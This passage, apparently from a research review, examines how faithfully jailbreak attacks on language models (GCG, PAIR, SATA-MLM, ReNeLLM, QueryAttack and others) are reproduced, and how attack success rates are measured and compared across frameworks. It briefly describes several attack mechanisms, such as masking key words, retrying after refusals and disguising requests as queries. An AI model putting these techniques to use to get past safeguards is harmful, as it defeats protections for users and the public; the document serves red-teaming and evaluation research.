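The case for fixing the three faults is strong because each can be judged by a standard outside the original attack paper. A valid input is one that a user could type, the right template is the one the developer specifies, and the right batched response is the one the model gives without batching. An engineer can apply all three standards without knowing the published success rate.

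Other changes have no such standard. For instance, when an attack's paper and its code disagree on how many wordings to try, either could be wrong. For the experiments in their position paper, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues started from the original authors' code where they could and sometimes asked those authors directly, which is probably the best way to settle such questions.

Tidying up an attack's code can also easily strengthen the attack. Jailbreak Foundry's copy of SATA-MLM, which hides a key word and has the model fill it in, had a success rate of 88.0%, compared with the published 68.0%. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to stronger retries. Retrying after a lost network connection repairs the experiment, but retrying after a refusal gives the attack another chance. If the copy retried after refusals, it would be a different attack from the published one, and the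 20 extra points would be that attack's result.

For judges, Beyer and colleagues tend to favor matching the original. Their companion package, JudgeZoo, implements 13 judges from earlier work and can run without the rest of the toolbox. It is meant to let researchers repeat the original judging exactly, and it prints a warning when someone departs from the original setup, for example by choosing a different language model. There is a reason to treat judges differently, since a judge defines what counts as success and a version with "improved" criteria measures something else. That reason doesn't apply to faults in a judge's code, and the team says it found some of those too.

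### Frameworks built by hand

Choosing between faithful and corrected code matters more in a framework that many people share. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assembles each attack from up to four kinds of component: a selector that picks promising candidates, a mutator that rewrites them, a constraint that discards hopeless ones, and an evaluator that scores the responses. ReNeLLM uses the same rephrasing component as AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, which evolve their wordings over many rounds, so a correction or mistake in that component affects all three attacks.

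EasyJailbreak tested eleven attacks on ten models with AdvBench requests and a single GPT-4 Turbo judge, using the settings in each attack's own paper. Its results table omits the published rates, and some of the differences are large. On GPT-4, ReNeLLM scored 38%, against 58.9% in the published result and 72.4% for Jailbreak Foundry's copy, while PAIR scored 20%, against published rates of 48% and 62%. All the ReNeLLM figures come from AdvBench requests with some version of GPT-4 as the judge, so neither the request dataset nor the judge's model family explains the gap. It could still come from the judge's instructions, the version of the target model or a mistake in the copy.

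HarmBench, also from 2024, includes defences as well as attacks, has its own trained judge, and covers requests about copyright and images that most other collections leave out. The position paper found that HarmBench's GCG code, like another widely used version, often fails to reject impossible inputs. This is a problem in a shared framework because other teams copy from it. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues themselves adapted HarmBench's code for attacks whose authors had released none.

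TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT also standardise the interfaces between attacks, datasets and judges, according to Fang and colleagues, but a common interface does not ensure that the code behind it is correct.

Many researchers write their own code for each paper instead of using shared frameworks. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to frameworks that are inflexible, unreliable or so complex that they hide the underlying problems. They add that universities give little credit for years of maintenance. Researchers' avoidance of frameworks somewhat weakens the case for correcting shared implementations, since a fix helps only those who use the library and install the update.

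### Keeping the outputs instead of the code

JailbreakBench archives what the attacks produce, which avoids the question of whose code is right. Chao and colleagues expected attackers to adapt their methods to each defence, so they saw little point in standardising on one version of the code. For every request, the archive holds the attack's final input, the target model's response, the judge's verdict and details of the run such as the number of queries.

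Such a record remains useful when the code no longer runs or the provider has withdrawn the model. Anyone can read the responses and decide whether the claimed successes are real, or score them again with a newer judge. However, JailbreakBench cuts responses off at 150 tokens by default, so a judge assessing whether an answer is complete may have only its beginning.

The archive also gives some protection against the tokenisation fault. It stores inputs as text, and JailbreakBench sends that text to the model to obtain the response, so a suffix that works only as a token sequence the tokeniser would never produce should fail. *AdversariaLLM* records every token the model received at every step, including those from the template. This helps when a template inserts the current date, because the same code then sends a slightly different input each day.

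An archive of attack inputs can't show how well an attack works on a new model. Researchers can replay the old inputs, but PAIR and GCG are procedures for finding inputs, and a replay leaves out the search. In JailbreakBench's results, GCG suffixes optimised on the open model Vicuna succeeded on 80% of requests to Vicuna, 47% to GPT-3.5 and 4% to GPT-4. The 4% applies only to those suffixes. A search aimed at GPT-4 might do far better, though GCG itself can't run on a model whose internals are hidden.

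The same applies to defences. PAIR's archived inputs for GPT-3.5 succeeded on 71% of requests, but on only 5% when Chao and colleagues replayed them against the same model with SmoothLLM, a defence that compares responses to several randomly altered copies of an input. A fresh run of PAIR would have reworded its inputs in response to the defended model's refusals. Chao and colleagues therefore treat the success rate of replayed attacks as only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed. The bound may become looser over time, because developers can train new models on a public archive. Chao and colleagues hoped they would, since this could make models safer, but a model trained to refuse the archived inputs may still comply with new ones from the same attack.

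### The reply from those who match published rates

One argument for matching is that a corrected attack and a badly copied one may be hard to tell apart, because both miss the published figure. The direction of the gap doesn't distinguish them, since the white-space correction raised GCG's rate by 28 points on one model and the developer's own template lowered it by 8 on another. If a maintainer can explain every gap as a correction, no success rate can be evidence that the copy is wrong.

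Reported ASRs for GCG on Llama 2 7B vary widely: 3% in JailbreakBench, 46% in EasyJailbreak, and 91% in the position paper with the white-space token in place. The three teams used different requests and judges, and the 91% counts success at any step of the search. JailbreakBench attributes its low GCG rates to harder requests and a stricter judge. That may be the whole explanation, but JailbreakBench used GCG's default code, so a missing white-space token could also have contributed. The three rates alone can't show whether it did.

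Published rates have also exposed faults that reading the code did not. After Jailbreak Foundry's agents had written and audited their modules, the six with the largest shortfalls still averaged 16.2 points below the rates in their papers. A further round of repair improved five of them and cut the average shortfall to 7.6 points. Without published figures to compare against, the team would have had little reason to recheck the modules.

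This is a good reason to compare results with published figures, but a weaker reason to treat a match as the goal. Suppose GCG's published rate on Llama 2 had come from code that omitted the white-space token. A copy with the same omission would match that rate and pass, while a correct copy would score far higher. Jailbreak Foundry wouldn't reject the correct copy, because it repairs only modules that score too low, but would record a large reproduction gap.

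The two sides also focus on different attacks. The strongest evidence for correction comes from GCG, which manipulates tokens and needs access to the model's internals. Jailbreak Foundry covers only attacks that use ordinary text, mostly against commercial models, where the provider applies the chat template. Token merges and wrong templates are much less likely to affect those attacks, so published success rates are a more reliable guide for them than for GCG on an open model.

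A maintainer could satisfy both sides by first reproducing the original code with its faults, checking that version against the published rate, and then applying each correction separately and reporting the change. A match would show that the copy is faithful, and the later runs would show what each correction did. This takes more computing time and requires a model that is still available in its original version. *AdversariaLLM* reports runs before and after the fixes for GCG. For the other eleven attacks in the toolbox, it gives neither such a comparison nor a published rate to compare with the new code's results.

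## The case that a success rate does not belong to the attack alone

People who want a copy to match the published rate and people who want it corrected both compare a new figure with an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when such a comparison is meaningful, starting from the premise that a success rate reflects the test conditions as well as the attack. They write mainly about claims that one attack is stronger than another or one model safer, but their reasoning applies equally to comparing a rebuilt attack with its original.

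### From a count to a claim

Suppose that 65% of the patients in a trial who receive a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. These figures describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who expects other patients to benefit is making an inference, and one who calls the new treatment superior is making an evaluation, since side effects and cost might matter too. The inference is about the survival rate among all such patients, which nobody observes. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand, and the trial's figure an estimate of it. Two-year and three-year survival are different estimands, so it would be a mistake to compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however large the trial.

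Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to jailbreak attacks. Their argument has four premises:

1. A claim that an attack is strong, or a model safe, goes beyond the responses in one experiment. The success rate is therefore an estimate of something more general.
2. That estimand depends on what counts as success, which requests are of interest, what the attacker may know, change and spend, and how several responses combine into one verdict per request.
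3. Papers differ on all of these and still call every result an attack success rate.
4. Even when the estimand is clear, an experiment can miss it, because the requests on the list and the judge are only stand-ins for what the researcher has in mind.

For an attack that gets one response per request, the estimand is

$$\alpha=\Pr_{q\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(y_q,q)=1\big],$$

where *D* is the distribution of requests of interest, *y<sub>q</sub>* is the target model's response to the attacked version of request *q*, and *s* is an ideal judge that applies the intended definition of success without error. A real experiment replaces *D* with a list of perhaps 50 requests and *s* with an imperfect judge.

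A comparison of two success rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that the estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, be worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which requires that each rate measure its own estimand accurately. Adding more requests of the same kind does not help if the rates measure different things or if either rate is inaccurate.

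This position is milder than the same group's earlier one. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, 2024), a workshop paper, argued that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. Taken literally, that would rule out comparing almost any reproduction with its original, since the copy always runs later. The later paper allows the comparison when both conditions hold. It also exempts tests that only look for an example of bad behaviour. If a rebuilt attack gets one plainly harmful answer from a new model, the model is vulnerable, whatever rate the original paper reported.

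### Different questions and wrong answers

The paper's main example of incoherence is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG, a suffix-search attack. The same classifier judged both, but the 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each request, as chosen by a scoring model, while the 31% came from a single response. The comparison is therefore unsound even if both figures are accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG the same number of attempts by trying 392 of the 500 suffixes it produces during its search.

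Researchers use the same name for different success rates. Suppose an attack has two templates and is tested on ten requests. The first template succeeds on requests 1 to 4 and the second on requests 4 to 7. The best rate for a single template is 40%, but at least one template succeeds on 70% of the requests. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the paper on the GPTFuzzer attack uses "Top-1" for the first kind of rate, while a large comparison of 17 attacks uses it for something like the second. In this example, an engineer who reproduced the attack code perfectly but picked the wrong meaning would be off by 30 percentage points.

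The choice of requests can make a success rate inaccurate. The same comparison of 17 attacks reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, and presented this as evidence that the models break OpenAI's own policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against the policy and found one that would clearly break it if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. Many of the requests are questions about whether the model can do something forbidden, not instructions to do it. The models may well have answered over 80% of the time, but that figure does not measure how often they broke the policy.

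The judge is the other source of inaccuracy. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one response per request, the expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which an attack succeeds on half of all requests to each of two models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The expected measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards success on one model and towards failure on the other. They therefore don't consider a shared benchmark sufficient, since everyone can use the same judge and still get rates with different errors.

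### One attack on two sets of requests

The same attack can have different success rates on different sets of requests, even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose an attack gets the target model to answer exactly half of the requests it would otherwise refuse. On one set of 50 requests, the model answers 20 without any attack and refuses 30. With the attack, it answers those 20 and 15 of the other 30, so 35 of the 50 requests succeed and the rate is 70%. On another set of 50, the model refuses every request without the attack and answers 25 with it, so the rate is 50%.

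The attack is equally strong in both tests if strength means the share of refusals it breaks. The 20-point difference comes entirely from requests that needed no attack. Let *b* be the share of requests that the model answers anyway, *h* the share of refusals that the attack breaks, and *r* the success rate. If the attack never spoils an answer that the model would have given, then

$$r=b+h(1-b),\qquad h=\frac{r-b}{1-b}.$$

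The first set gives (0.7 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.5 directly.

The two rates measure different things, and each is correct for its own set of requests. But the first rate can also be inaccurate. If the first set was supposed to contain only forbidden requests, and the model answers 20 of them because they are harmless, then 70% overstates how often the attack produces a forbidden answer.

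Researchers run into the same problem when they compare kinds of harm within a single benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another, then comparing the marks. They make an exception when the requests in each category reflect what people actually ask a deployed system. A higher rate then means that the system complies more often in that category in practice, though not that it is inherently weaker there.

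Baselines differ between models as well as between sets. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG against three small open models on the same 50 requests and also sent each request unaltered. With one response per request and a Qwen3 model as the judge, the counts were:

| Target model | Successes without attack | Successes with GCG | Refusals broken, if GCG spoiled no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 12 of 50 | 17 of 50 (34%) | 5 of 38 (13%) |
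| Qwen3 | 0 of 50 | 14 of 50 (28%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| Llama 2 | 0 of 50 | 9 of 50 (18%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

GCG had its highest success rate on Vicuna but broke the smallest share of refusals there, assuming that all 12 requests that succeeded without the attack also succeeded with it. But an attack can make a request fail that would otherwise have succeeded. In the same experiment, translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded on only 3 of the 50 requests to Vicuna, so at least 9 of the original 12 failed. If all 12 had failed under GCG, it would have broken 17 of 38 refusals, or 45%, and Vicuna would have the highest share instead. The totals don't show how many of the 12 failed under GCG. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the outcome of every request so that readers can see where an attack adds successes, though their own tables give only totals.

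### When a match means something

Testing a rebuilt attack on different requests from those in the original paper can make a faithful copy look wrong or a damaged copy look right. Suppose the original paper reported 50% on the set that the model always refuses, and an engineer tests the copy on the other set, where the model answers 20 of the 50 requests without an attack. A faithful copy breaks half of the 30 refusals and scores 70%, for a reproduction gap of +20 points. A damaged copy that breaks only 5 of the 30 refusals succeeds on 25 requests in total and scores 50%. Its gap is zero, although it breaks a sixth of refusals where the original broke half.

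A matching figure is therefore informative about the copy only if both figures estimate the same quantity.

On the other hand, the second condition is stricter than a check on a copy requires, because the engineer only needs both rates to measure the same quantity with the same errors. To show that a precise definition can be worthless, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a researcher who defines a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety, but a faithful copy, tested on the same requests and model, would elicit the word about as often as the original did. A judge that is wrong in a consistent way would also work for this check, because its errors affect both rates alike.

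This makes reproduction easier than the full argument might suggest, but it also limits what a successful reproduction can show. If the original judge counted useless answers as successes, a close match confirms that the copy gets useless answers at the same rate, but adds no evidence that the attack is dangerous.

### Whether matched settings hold the quantity fixed

Matched-setting evaluation is meant to address this problem by keeping the original paper's conditions. Fang and colleagues also adopt each paper's own definition of success, so they don't have to decide whether it is a good one. If everything except the code is the same, any gap between the original and reproduced success rates must come from the code or from chance.

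The reply is that nobody can hold a setting fixed if the paper doesn't state it. In their review of the literature, Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the success rate were frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation, though they don't give a count. Beyer and colleagues also complain of undisclosed judging criteria and non-standard selections from datasets. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, reports in its blog post *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* that its engineers regularly have to reconstruct details that most papers don't disclose before they can reproduce a rate. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but its engineers also have plenty of experience, with a database of more than 400 papers.

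The published results for the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry allow a partial test of the reply. For three of the attacks, Fang and colleagues replaced the original human judges with GPT-4o, which may have changed what the success rate measures. The gaps for these attacks were −6.0, +2.0 and −4.2 points, so the substitution didn't cause a large visible discrepancy. That is compatible with the measurement argument, which doesn't require identical procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that measuring toxic speech in Canada requires different tests in English and French, and that these can still measure the same thing. GPT-4o may agree with the human judges, but a more lenient judge could also have offset the effect of a weakened copy. Distinguishing these explanations would require GPT-4o and the human judges to grade the same responses.

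The requests also may not always have been the same. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, so a single run over all of them can only produce a whole-number percentage. The seven published JailbreakBench rates that the team tried to reproduce are all whole numbers, but five of the seven reproduced rates are not (83.9%, 78.1%, 90.6% and, for two attacks, 87.5%). The harness leaves out requests that end in errors, which could explain these figures, as could a smaller sample or an average over several runs. If requests did drop out, losing a random few would hardly matter, but losing the ones that the model refuses most firmly would raise the rate without any change in the attack.

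The agent that repaired the six modules with large shortfalls was allowed to change both the module and the test harness written for each paper. Sometimes the harness is at fault and changing it is right. But if a paper is vague about its test protocol, the agent can close the gap by choosing an interpretation that gives a higher success rate. The published rate is then no longer an independent check on the reproduction, because it influenced how the reproduction's success rate was measured.

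The reply therefore works as a design, but its strength in a given case depends on how much the original authors recorded. Nguyen and colleagues list what a paper would have to include, such as the exact requests, model and tokeniser versions, random seeds, stopping rules, failed calls and retries, and the judge's instructions and threshold. Few authors are likely to record all of this. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their own paper, which is about this problem, leaves some details of how they selected responses unspecified.

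However, a missing detail matters only if the success rate depends on it, and an engineer can often find out by running the copy under each plausible reading of the paper. Suppose the published rate is 62% and the paper omits the number of attempts allowed. If every plausible number gives a rate between 58% and 65%, the omission is harmless and a match is still good evidence that the copy is faithful. If the rates range from 40% to 80%, some version of the copy will almost certainly come close to 62%, so a match is evidence only if the engineer chose that version before seeing the results.

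## How closely thirty rebuilt attacks track the originals

Fang and colleagues compare the success rate of each of their 30 rebuilt attacks with the published rate, so readers can check each match. In the conference abstract, they claim "high fidelity" and cite only the mean gap, +0.26 percentage points. The individual gaps range from −16.0 to +20.0 points, and a module misses its published rate by 5.7 points on average, in one direction or the other.

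### A mean near zero

In the results table, the printed gaps for QueryAttack, RTS-Attack and TrojFill don't equal the difference between the two rates beside them, so each row has at least one wrong number. Recalculating the gaps for all 30 attacks from the printed rates (a calculation made for this report, not a result from the paper) gives the same headline mean of +0.26, but raises the mean absolute gap from 5.7 to about 5.9.

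The paper also makes a smaller error in counting the gaps. It lists 16 above zero and 14 below, but GTA's gap is exactly zero because its score matched the originally reported 100%. On the software's package page, Fang and colleagues count 16 gaps at zero or above, which is consistent with GTA's result.

The mean gap is only +0.26 points because the positive and negative gaps almost cancel. The thirty gaps add up to +7.8 points, but their absolute values add up to about 177, so the positive gaps total about 92 points and the negative ones about 85. Doubling every gap would raise the mean only to +0.52, which would still look like excellent agreement.

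On average, the copies are neither much weaker nor much stronger than the originals. Errors in single modules will therefore partly offset each other in an average over many attacks, but this is little help to someone comparing two attacks. ISA's published success rate is 4 points higher than SATA-MLM's (72.0% against 68.0%), while its rate in the reproduction is 32 points lower (56.0% against 88.0%). The two papers may have used different settings, so the published order may mean little, but the 36-point change in the gap arose in the reproduction.

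### The largest misses

SATA-MLM has the largest gap, scoring 20.0 points above its published rate. SATA-ELP, a variant from the same paper, scored about 64.4% when the agents could consult the original code, 16.4 points above the published 48.0%. The 64.4% is a sum of two figures that the team gives for its runs with and without the code. ReNeLLM scored 13.5 points above its published rate. Only two attacks fell more than 10 points short: ISA, by 16.0 points, and SCP, an attack that starts from harmless writing, by 11.8. These five attacks account for about 78 of the 177 points of total difference, counting gaps in either direction. The other 25 differ from their published rates by 4.0 points on average.

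Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's high score to better reliability. They say their copy uses stronger retries and focuses consistently on the main masked word, so fewer attempts end in invalid output or an early refusal. If this is right, the module differs from the published attack in more than its retries, since the choice of word to mask is part of the method. Running the module with the original retry rule and word selection would show how much of the 20 points these changes explain.

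The comparison across ten models also uses the strengthened version of SATA-MLM. Citing those SATA-MLM scores as evidence about the published attack would probably overstate its strength.

The team attributes the shortfalls mainly to attacks with elaborate scaffolding and many unstated defaults, where a small mismatch in input structure, step order or retries can lower the success rate considerably. ISA, whose core logic was already faithful, is an exception. The team suspects that one cause there is the way the module passes text between its two rewriting steps. ISA is also sensitive to rewriting quality and to differences between model providers. The team reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it by changing one detail at a time.

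All three large overshoots were for attacks with published rates below 70%. This is partly a ceiling effect, because a copy of an attack with a published rate of 95% can overshoot by at most 5 points but can fall short by up to 95. Success rates also vary more by chance in the middle of the scale than near 100%.

Because the gaps vary so much, the mean is less precise than its two decimal places imply. The five large misses and the average size of the rest imply a standard deviation of at least 7.4 points across the 30 attacks. The standard error of the mean, which measures how much it might vary by chance, is then about 1.4 points. A system whose copies would average two points below the originals, or two points above, over many more attacks could plausibly have produced the same mean.

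### Repairs in one direction only

The published comparison covers the modules as they were after the repair pass, which targeted only those scoring more than 10 points below the originals. A module that scored 10 or 20 points too high stayed unchanged, so SATA-MLM, SATA-ELP and ReNeLLM still score above the originals.

Investigating copies that score below the originals is useful because a weak copy makes a target model look safer than it is. But raising low scores and leaving high ones alone will increase the mean gap, whether or not each repair is correct. The pass also treated the authors' repository as correct wherever it disagreed with the paper, while the earlier audit gave priority to the planner's specification. A repaired module may therefore follow the code on a point where an unrepaired one follows the paper.

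According to the paper's text, the pass moved the mean gap of six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. All of them improved except ISA. However, the six attacks marked as repaired in the results table have an average gap of about −5.7 points, not −7.6. The table might contain a later run, or the marks might cover a slightly different group.

If the −16.2 applies to the six marked attacks, undoing the repairs would lower their success rates by an average of 10.5 points, and the mean difference over all 30 attacks would drop from +0.26 to about −1.8. Using −7.6 as the final value gives about −1.5. Both estimates are small and could be due to chance, so the unrepaired modules still show no clear tendency to score above or below the published rates. Without the repairs, the typical gap between rebuilt and published rates would have been larger, at roughly 7.6 points or a little more, if all six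 attacks stayed below their published rates after the repairs.

The paper also describes large shortfalls as rare, with only two attacks more than 10 points low, but that count was taken after repairs. If all six attacks entered the repair pass under the 10-point rule, at least six had large shortfalls at first.

Some of the improvement might have happened without any repair. Attacks entered the repair pass because they had scored unusually low, and such scores are often partly bad luck, so a second run would tend to score higher even with the same code. To separate luck from repair, the team would have to rerun the old and new versions of each module on the same requests.

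The team's experiments with altered versions of the pipeline show a similar preference for high rates. In these experiments, the researchers gave one role at a time to Kimi K2.5, a different language model, or removed the planner or auditor entirely. For ReNeLLM, with its published rate of 58.9%, the results were:

| Pipeline | ASR of the ReNeLLM copy | Gap to the published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 72.4% | +13.5 |
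| Kimi K2.5 as planner | 54.0% | −4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 as coder | 64.0% | +5.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 as auditor | 66.0% | +7.1 |
| No auditor | 56.0% | −2.9 |
| No planner | 58.0% | −0.9 |

For ReNeLLM, all five altered pipelines had lower success rates than the full one and came closer to the published rate. Fang and colleagues nevertheless count the lower rates as losses and treat them as support for the full design. Judging by success rate or by closeness to the published rate makes no difference for GTA, because its published rate is 100% and a lower score is also a worse match.

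The experiment can't show that the planner and auditor improve ReNeLLM's fidelity, or that leaving out the planner does, because the team judged the results by how often the attack succeeded. That rate is weak evidence of whether the code follows the attack's steps, and differences of this size can come from chance when each run has few requests.

### What chance alone would produce

Two runs of the same attack rarely give exactly the same success rate. Suppose the attack has a true rate *p*, and the original and the copy are tested on *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> independently chosen requests. Even if the copy is perfect, the average size of the gap is approximately

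$$\mathbb{E}|\Delta|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}.$$

For a true rate of 85% and 50 requests in each run, the second square root is 7.1 points and the average gap is 5.7 points. That is almost the same as the average gap across the 30 attacks. Other combinations give similar values:

| True rate | Requests in the original test | Requests in the copy's test | Average gap from chance |
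|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 50 | 50 | 5.7 points |
| 85% | 500 | 50 | 4.2 points |
| 85% | 100 | 32 | 5.8 points |
| 60% | 50 | 50 | 7.8 points |

The example commands on the package page use between 5 and 50 requests. The published rates are better evidence of how many requests the actual experiments used, because a small test can produce only certain percentages. With 50 requests and no errors, every percentage must be an even number. DeepInception's 42.0%, ISA's 56.0% and SATA-MLM's 88.0% fit this pattern, and so do all 15 results from the altered pipelines.

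The rates on JailbreakBench requests appear to come from a smaller sample. The reproduced rates of 78.1%, 87.5% and 90.6% equal 25, 28 and 29 successes out of 32. The rate of 83.9% equals 26 out of 31, which the harness would report if one of 32 requests had ended in an error. Multiples of 32 would also fit, and averages over several runs might too. ReNeLLM's 72.4% fits neither 32 nor 50 requests. The counts are therefore inferred from rounded percentages, but 32 and 50 are the simplest explanation for most of these figures.

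The calculation so far assumes that the two runs use different requests. A matched-setting evaluation tries to use the same ones, which reduces the error, because a request that is easy for the attack in one run will usually be easy in the other. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that the attack succeeds on request *i* in any one run. The variance in the formula above splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)+\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

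The first part comes from randomness in repeated runs on the same request. The second comes from differences between requests, and it disappears when both runs use the same full list of requests.

Suppose an attack always succeeds on 40 of 50 requests, never succeeds on 5 and succeeds half the time on the other 5. Its true rate is 85%. Two runs on these 50 requests can differ only on the last 5, so the average gap between their success rates is about 2.5 points instead of 5.7. If the target model always gave the same response to the same input and the attack had no random steps, the gap would be zero.

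Sharing only part of the list of requests helps less. If the original paper used all 100 JailbreakBench requests and the team tested its copy on a random 32 of them, a perfect copy's success rate would still differ from the published one by about 4.2 percentage points on average, even if the responses involved no randomness.

The average gap of 5.9 points is hard to interpret without knowing which requests each test used. If most pairs of tests used the same 50 requests, chance probably explains less than half of the typical gap, and differences in code, judges or model versions must explain much of the rest. If the tests used different requests or small subsets, chance could explain nearly all of the gap.

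Even some of the large gaps could be due to chance. If the original and rebuilt attacks were each tested on 50 independently chosen requests, SATA-MLM's 20-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, ISA's 16-point gap about 1.7, and ReNeLLM's 13.5-point gap about 1.4. Among 30 comparisons, one or two would exceed 2 standard errors by chance. If the original SATA-MLM test had 500 requests instead of 50, its gap would be about 3.3 standard errors, which chance is unlikely to explain.

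The same uncertainty can hide faults. Suppose a copy succeeds on 75% of requests in the long run and the original on 85%. With 50 independent requests each, the copy would score less than 5 points below the original, or above it, about a quarter of the time. Sampling error can also make a perfect copy look faulty. If the true rate is 85%, about 8% of perfect copies would fall more than 10 points short, so two or three out of 30 such copies would enter the repair pass unnecessarily.

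A more sensitive test would run the original code and the copy on the same requests against the same version of the target model, then compare the outcomes request by request. If both succeed on the same 35 of 50 requests, and each succeeds on seven others where the other fails, their success rates are identical even though their outcomes differ on 14 requests. This test is possible for many of the 22 attacks with usable repositories, at least where the original code still runs, and it doesn't depend on an old published rate.

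### One setting, replaced judges and lost requests

Each copy is compared with only one published rate, the one for the newest GPT-family model in the original paper's main results. This rule kept the team from choosing whichever result its copy happened to match, but a single rate is fairly easy to match by accident. A copy that reproduced a paper's whole pattern of results, such as high rates on two models and low rates on three others, would be much more convincing, because most faults would affect some targets more than others.

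The team replaced human judges with GPT-4o for three attacks. The gaps for these attacks have an average size of 4.1 points, no larger than for the rest. Leaving them out would raise the overall mean gap from +0.26 to about +0.6, so the substitution has little effect on that mean, though it may have changed the results for individual attacks.

The harness drops requests whose model calls fail, which can also change a gap by a few points. If the 83.9% above is 26 out of 31, counting the dropped request as a failure would lower it to 81.3%. PUZZLED's reproduced rate of 79.2% would fit 38 out of 48 requests, and counting two dropped requests as failures would lower it to 76.0%.

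Whether this biases the gap depends on how the original experiments counted failed calls. Compared with counting errors as failures, the harness's rule can only raise the reproduced rate. If an attack succeeds on 85% of completed requests and one request in 50 returns an error, excluding the errors adds 1.7 points. That is small for a single attack, but more than six times the mean gap on which the paper bases its claim of fidelity.

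### Checks on the code itself

Fang and colleagues also inspected some of the modules directly. In their talk, they describe these inspections as targeted checks and say they are not an exhaustive proof for all 30 attacks.

One check compared the original Past-Tense attack with its copy on three JailbreakBench requests. On one request, both versions succeeded on the first attempt. On another, the original succeeded on its first attempt and the copy on its third. On the last, both failed after using all 20 rewrites the attack allows.

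The failed request is the most informative because it shows that the copy contains the retry loop and stops at the same limit as the original. The matching outcomes are weaker evidence, because even with three matches out of three, the two versions could still disagree on as many as 63% of requests, at the 95% confidence level.

For QueryAttack, the researchers examined 50 generated inputs. All of them had the intended form of a database query, with a place for the harmful target, though the wording differed from the original's. This is good evidence that the template works reliably, but the form is also the easiest part of the attack for code to get right. The check covered only one of the several query languages the attack can imitate, and a correct form doesn't guarantee that the words inside it preserve the original request equally well.

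The most detailed check was a manual comparison of four modules with their authors' repositories. The researchers scored eight criteria from 0 to 2: core steps, control flow, search and attempt budget, prompts, parameters, selection or scoring, stored state, and unsupported additions. A module passed if none of the first seven criteria scored 0 and no addition changed its behaviour. All four passed:

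| Attack | Gap in points | Score | Reasons for lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | +0.4 | 16 of 16 | None |
| TrojFill | −6.3 as printed | 15 of 16 | Fallback code that never runs |
| ReNeLLM | +13.5 | 13 of 16 | Fixed temperature, different bookkeeping, fallback code that never runs |
| ABJ | +4.9 | 12 of 16 | Different default helper model, an added fallback branch, a different success rule outside the default settings |

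The scores are slightly generous because a criterion that doesn't apply counts as 2 points. ABJ, an attack that disguises the request as an analysis task, has no selection or scoring step, so its score on the criteria that apply is 10 out of 14. The one-point deduction for changing the helper model may also be too small. The original default came from a provider that was no longer available, and the team substituted GPT-4o mini. If the attack depends heavily on the helper, a different one could noticeably change the success rate even though every step in the code is the same.

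For TrojFill, the researchers found no difference in the attack's mechanism that would explain the lower rate, so they attribute it to the interface or to conditions during the run. Chance explains it at least as well, since a gap of about 6 points is ordinary with 50 requests. TrojFill is also one of the three attacks whose printed gap doesn't match its rates.

The audit covered all four search types and a wide range of gaps, but it left out SATA-MLM, SATA-ELP, ISA and SCP, which have four of the five largest misses discussed above. This kind of audit isn't possible for the eight attacks without usable repositories. Even if the four audited modules had been a random sample, which they were not, four passes out of four would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% among the other modules. The audit is stronger evidence about the four modules themselves, since a person compared each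 one with its source.

All 30 modules also went through the pipeline's own auditor. To test whether repeated audits inflate the success rates, Fang and colleagues compared the number of audit rounds for each attack with its average success rate on the ten target models. The correlation was weak, at 0.186, and not statistically significant. With only 30 attacks, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.5, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Comparing audit rounds with the gap between the reproduced and published success rates would be more relevant to fidelity.

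The auditor's approval is weaker evidence than the manual comparison because the auditor checks the module against the planner's specification and does not reread the paper. In one experiment, Kimi K2.5 replaced the usual planner while the coder and auditor stayed the same, and the copy of GTA scored 46.0%, against 100% for the full pipeline. With no planner, it scored 94.0%. Fang and colleagues conclude that a poor plan can be worse than no plan. The auditor evidently didn't prevent the drop, and the fault became visible when the harness measured the success rate. A misreading that lowered the score by 5 points instead of 54 would be very hard to tell from chance with so few requests.

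## How much depends on details the paper leaves out

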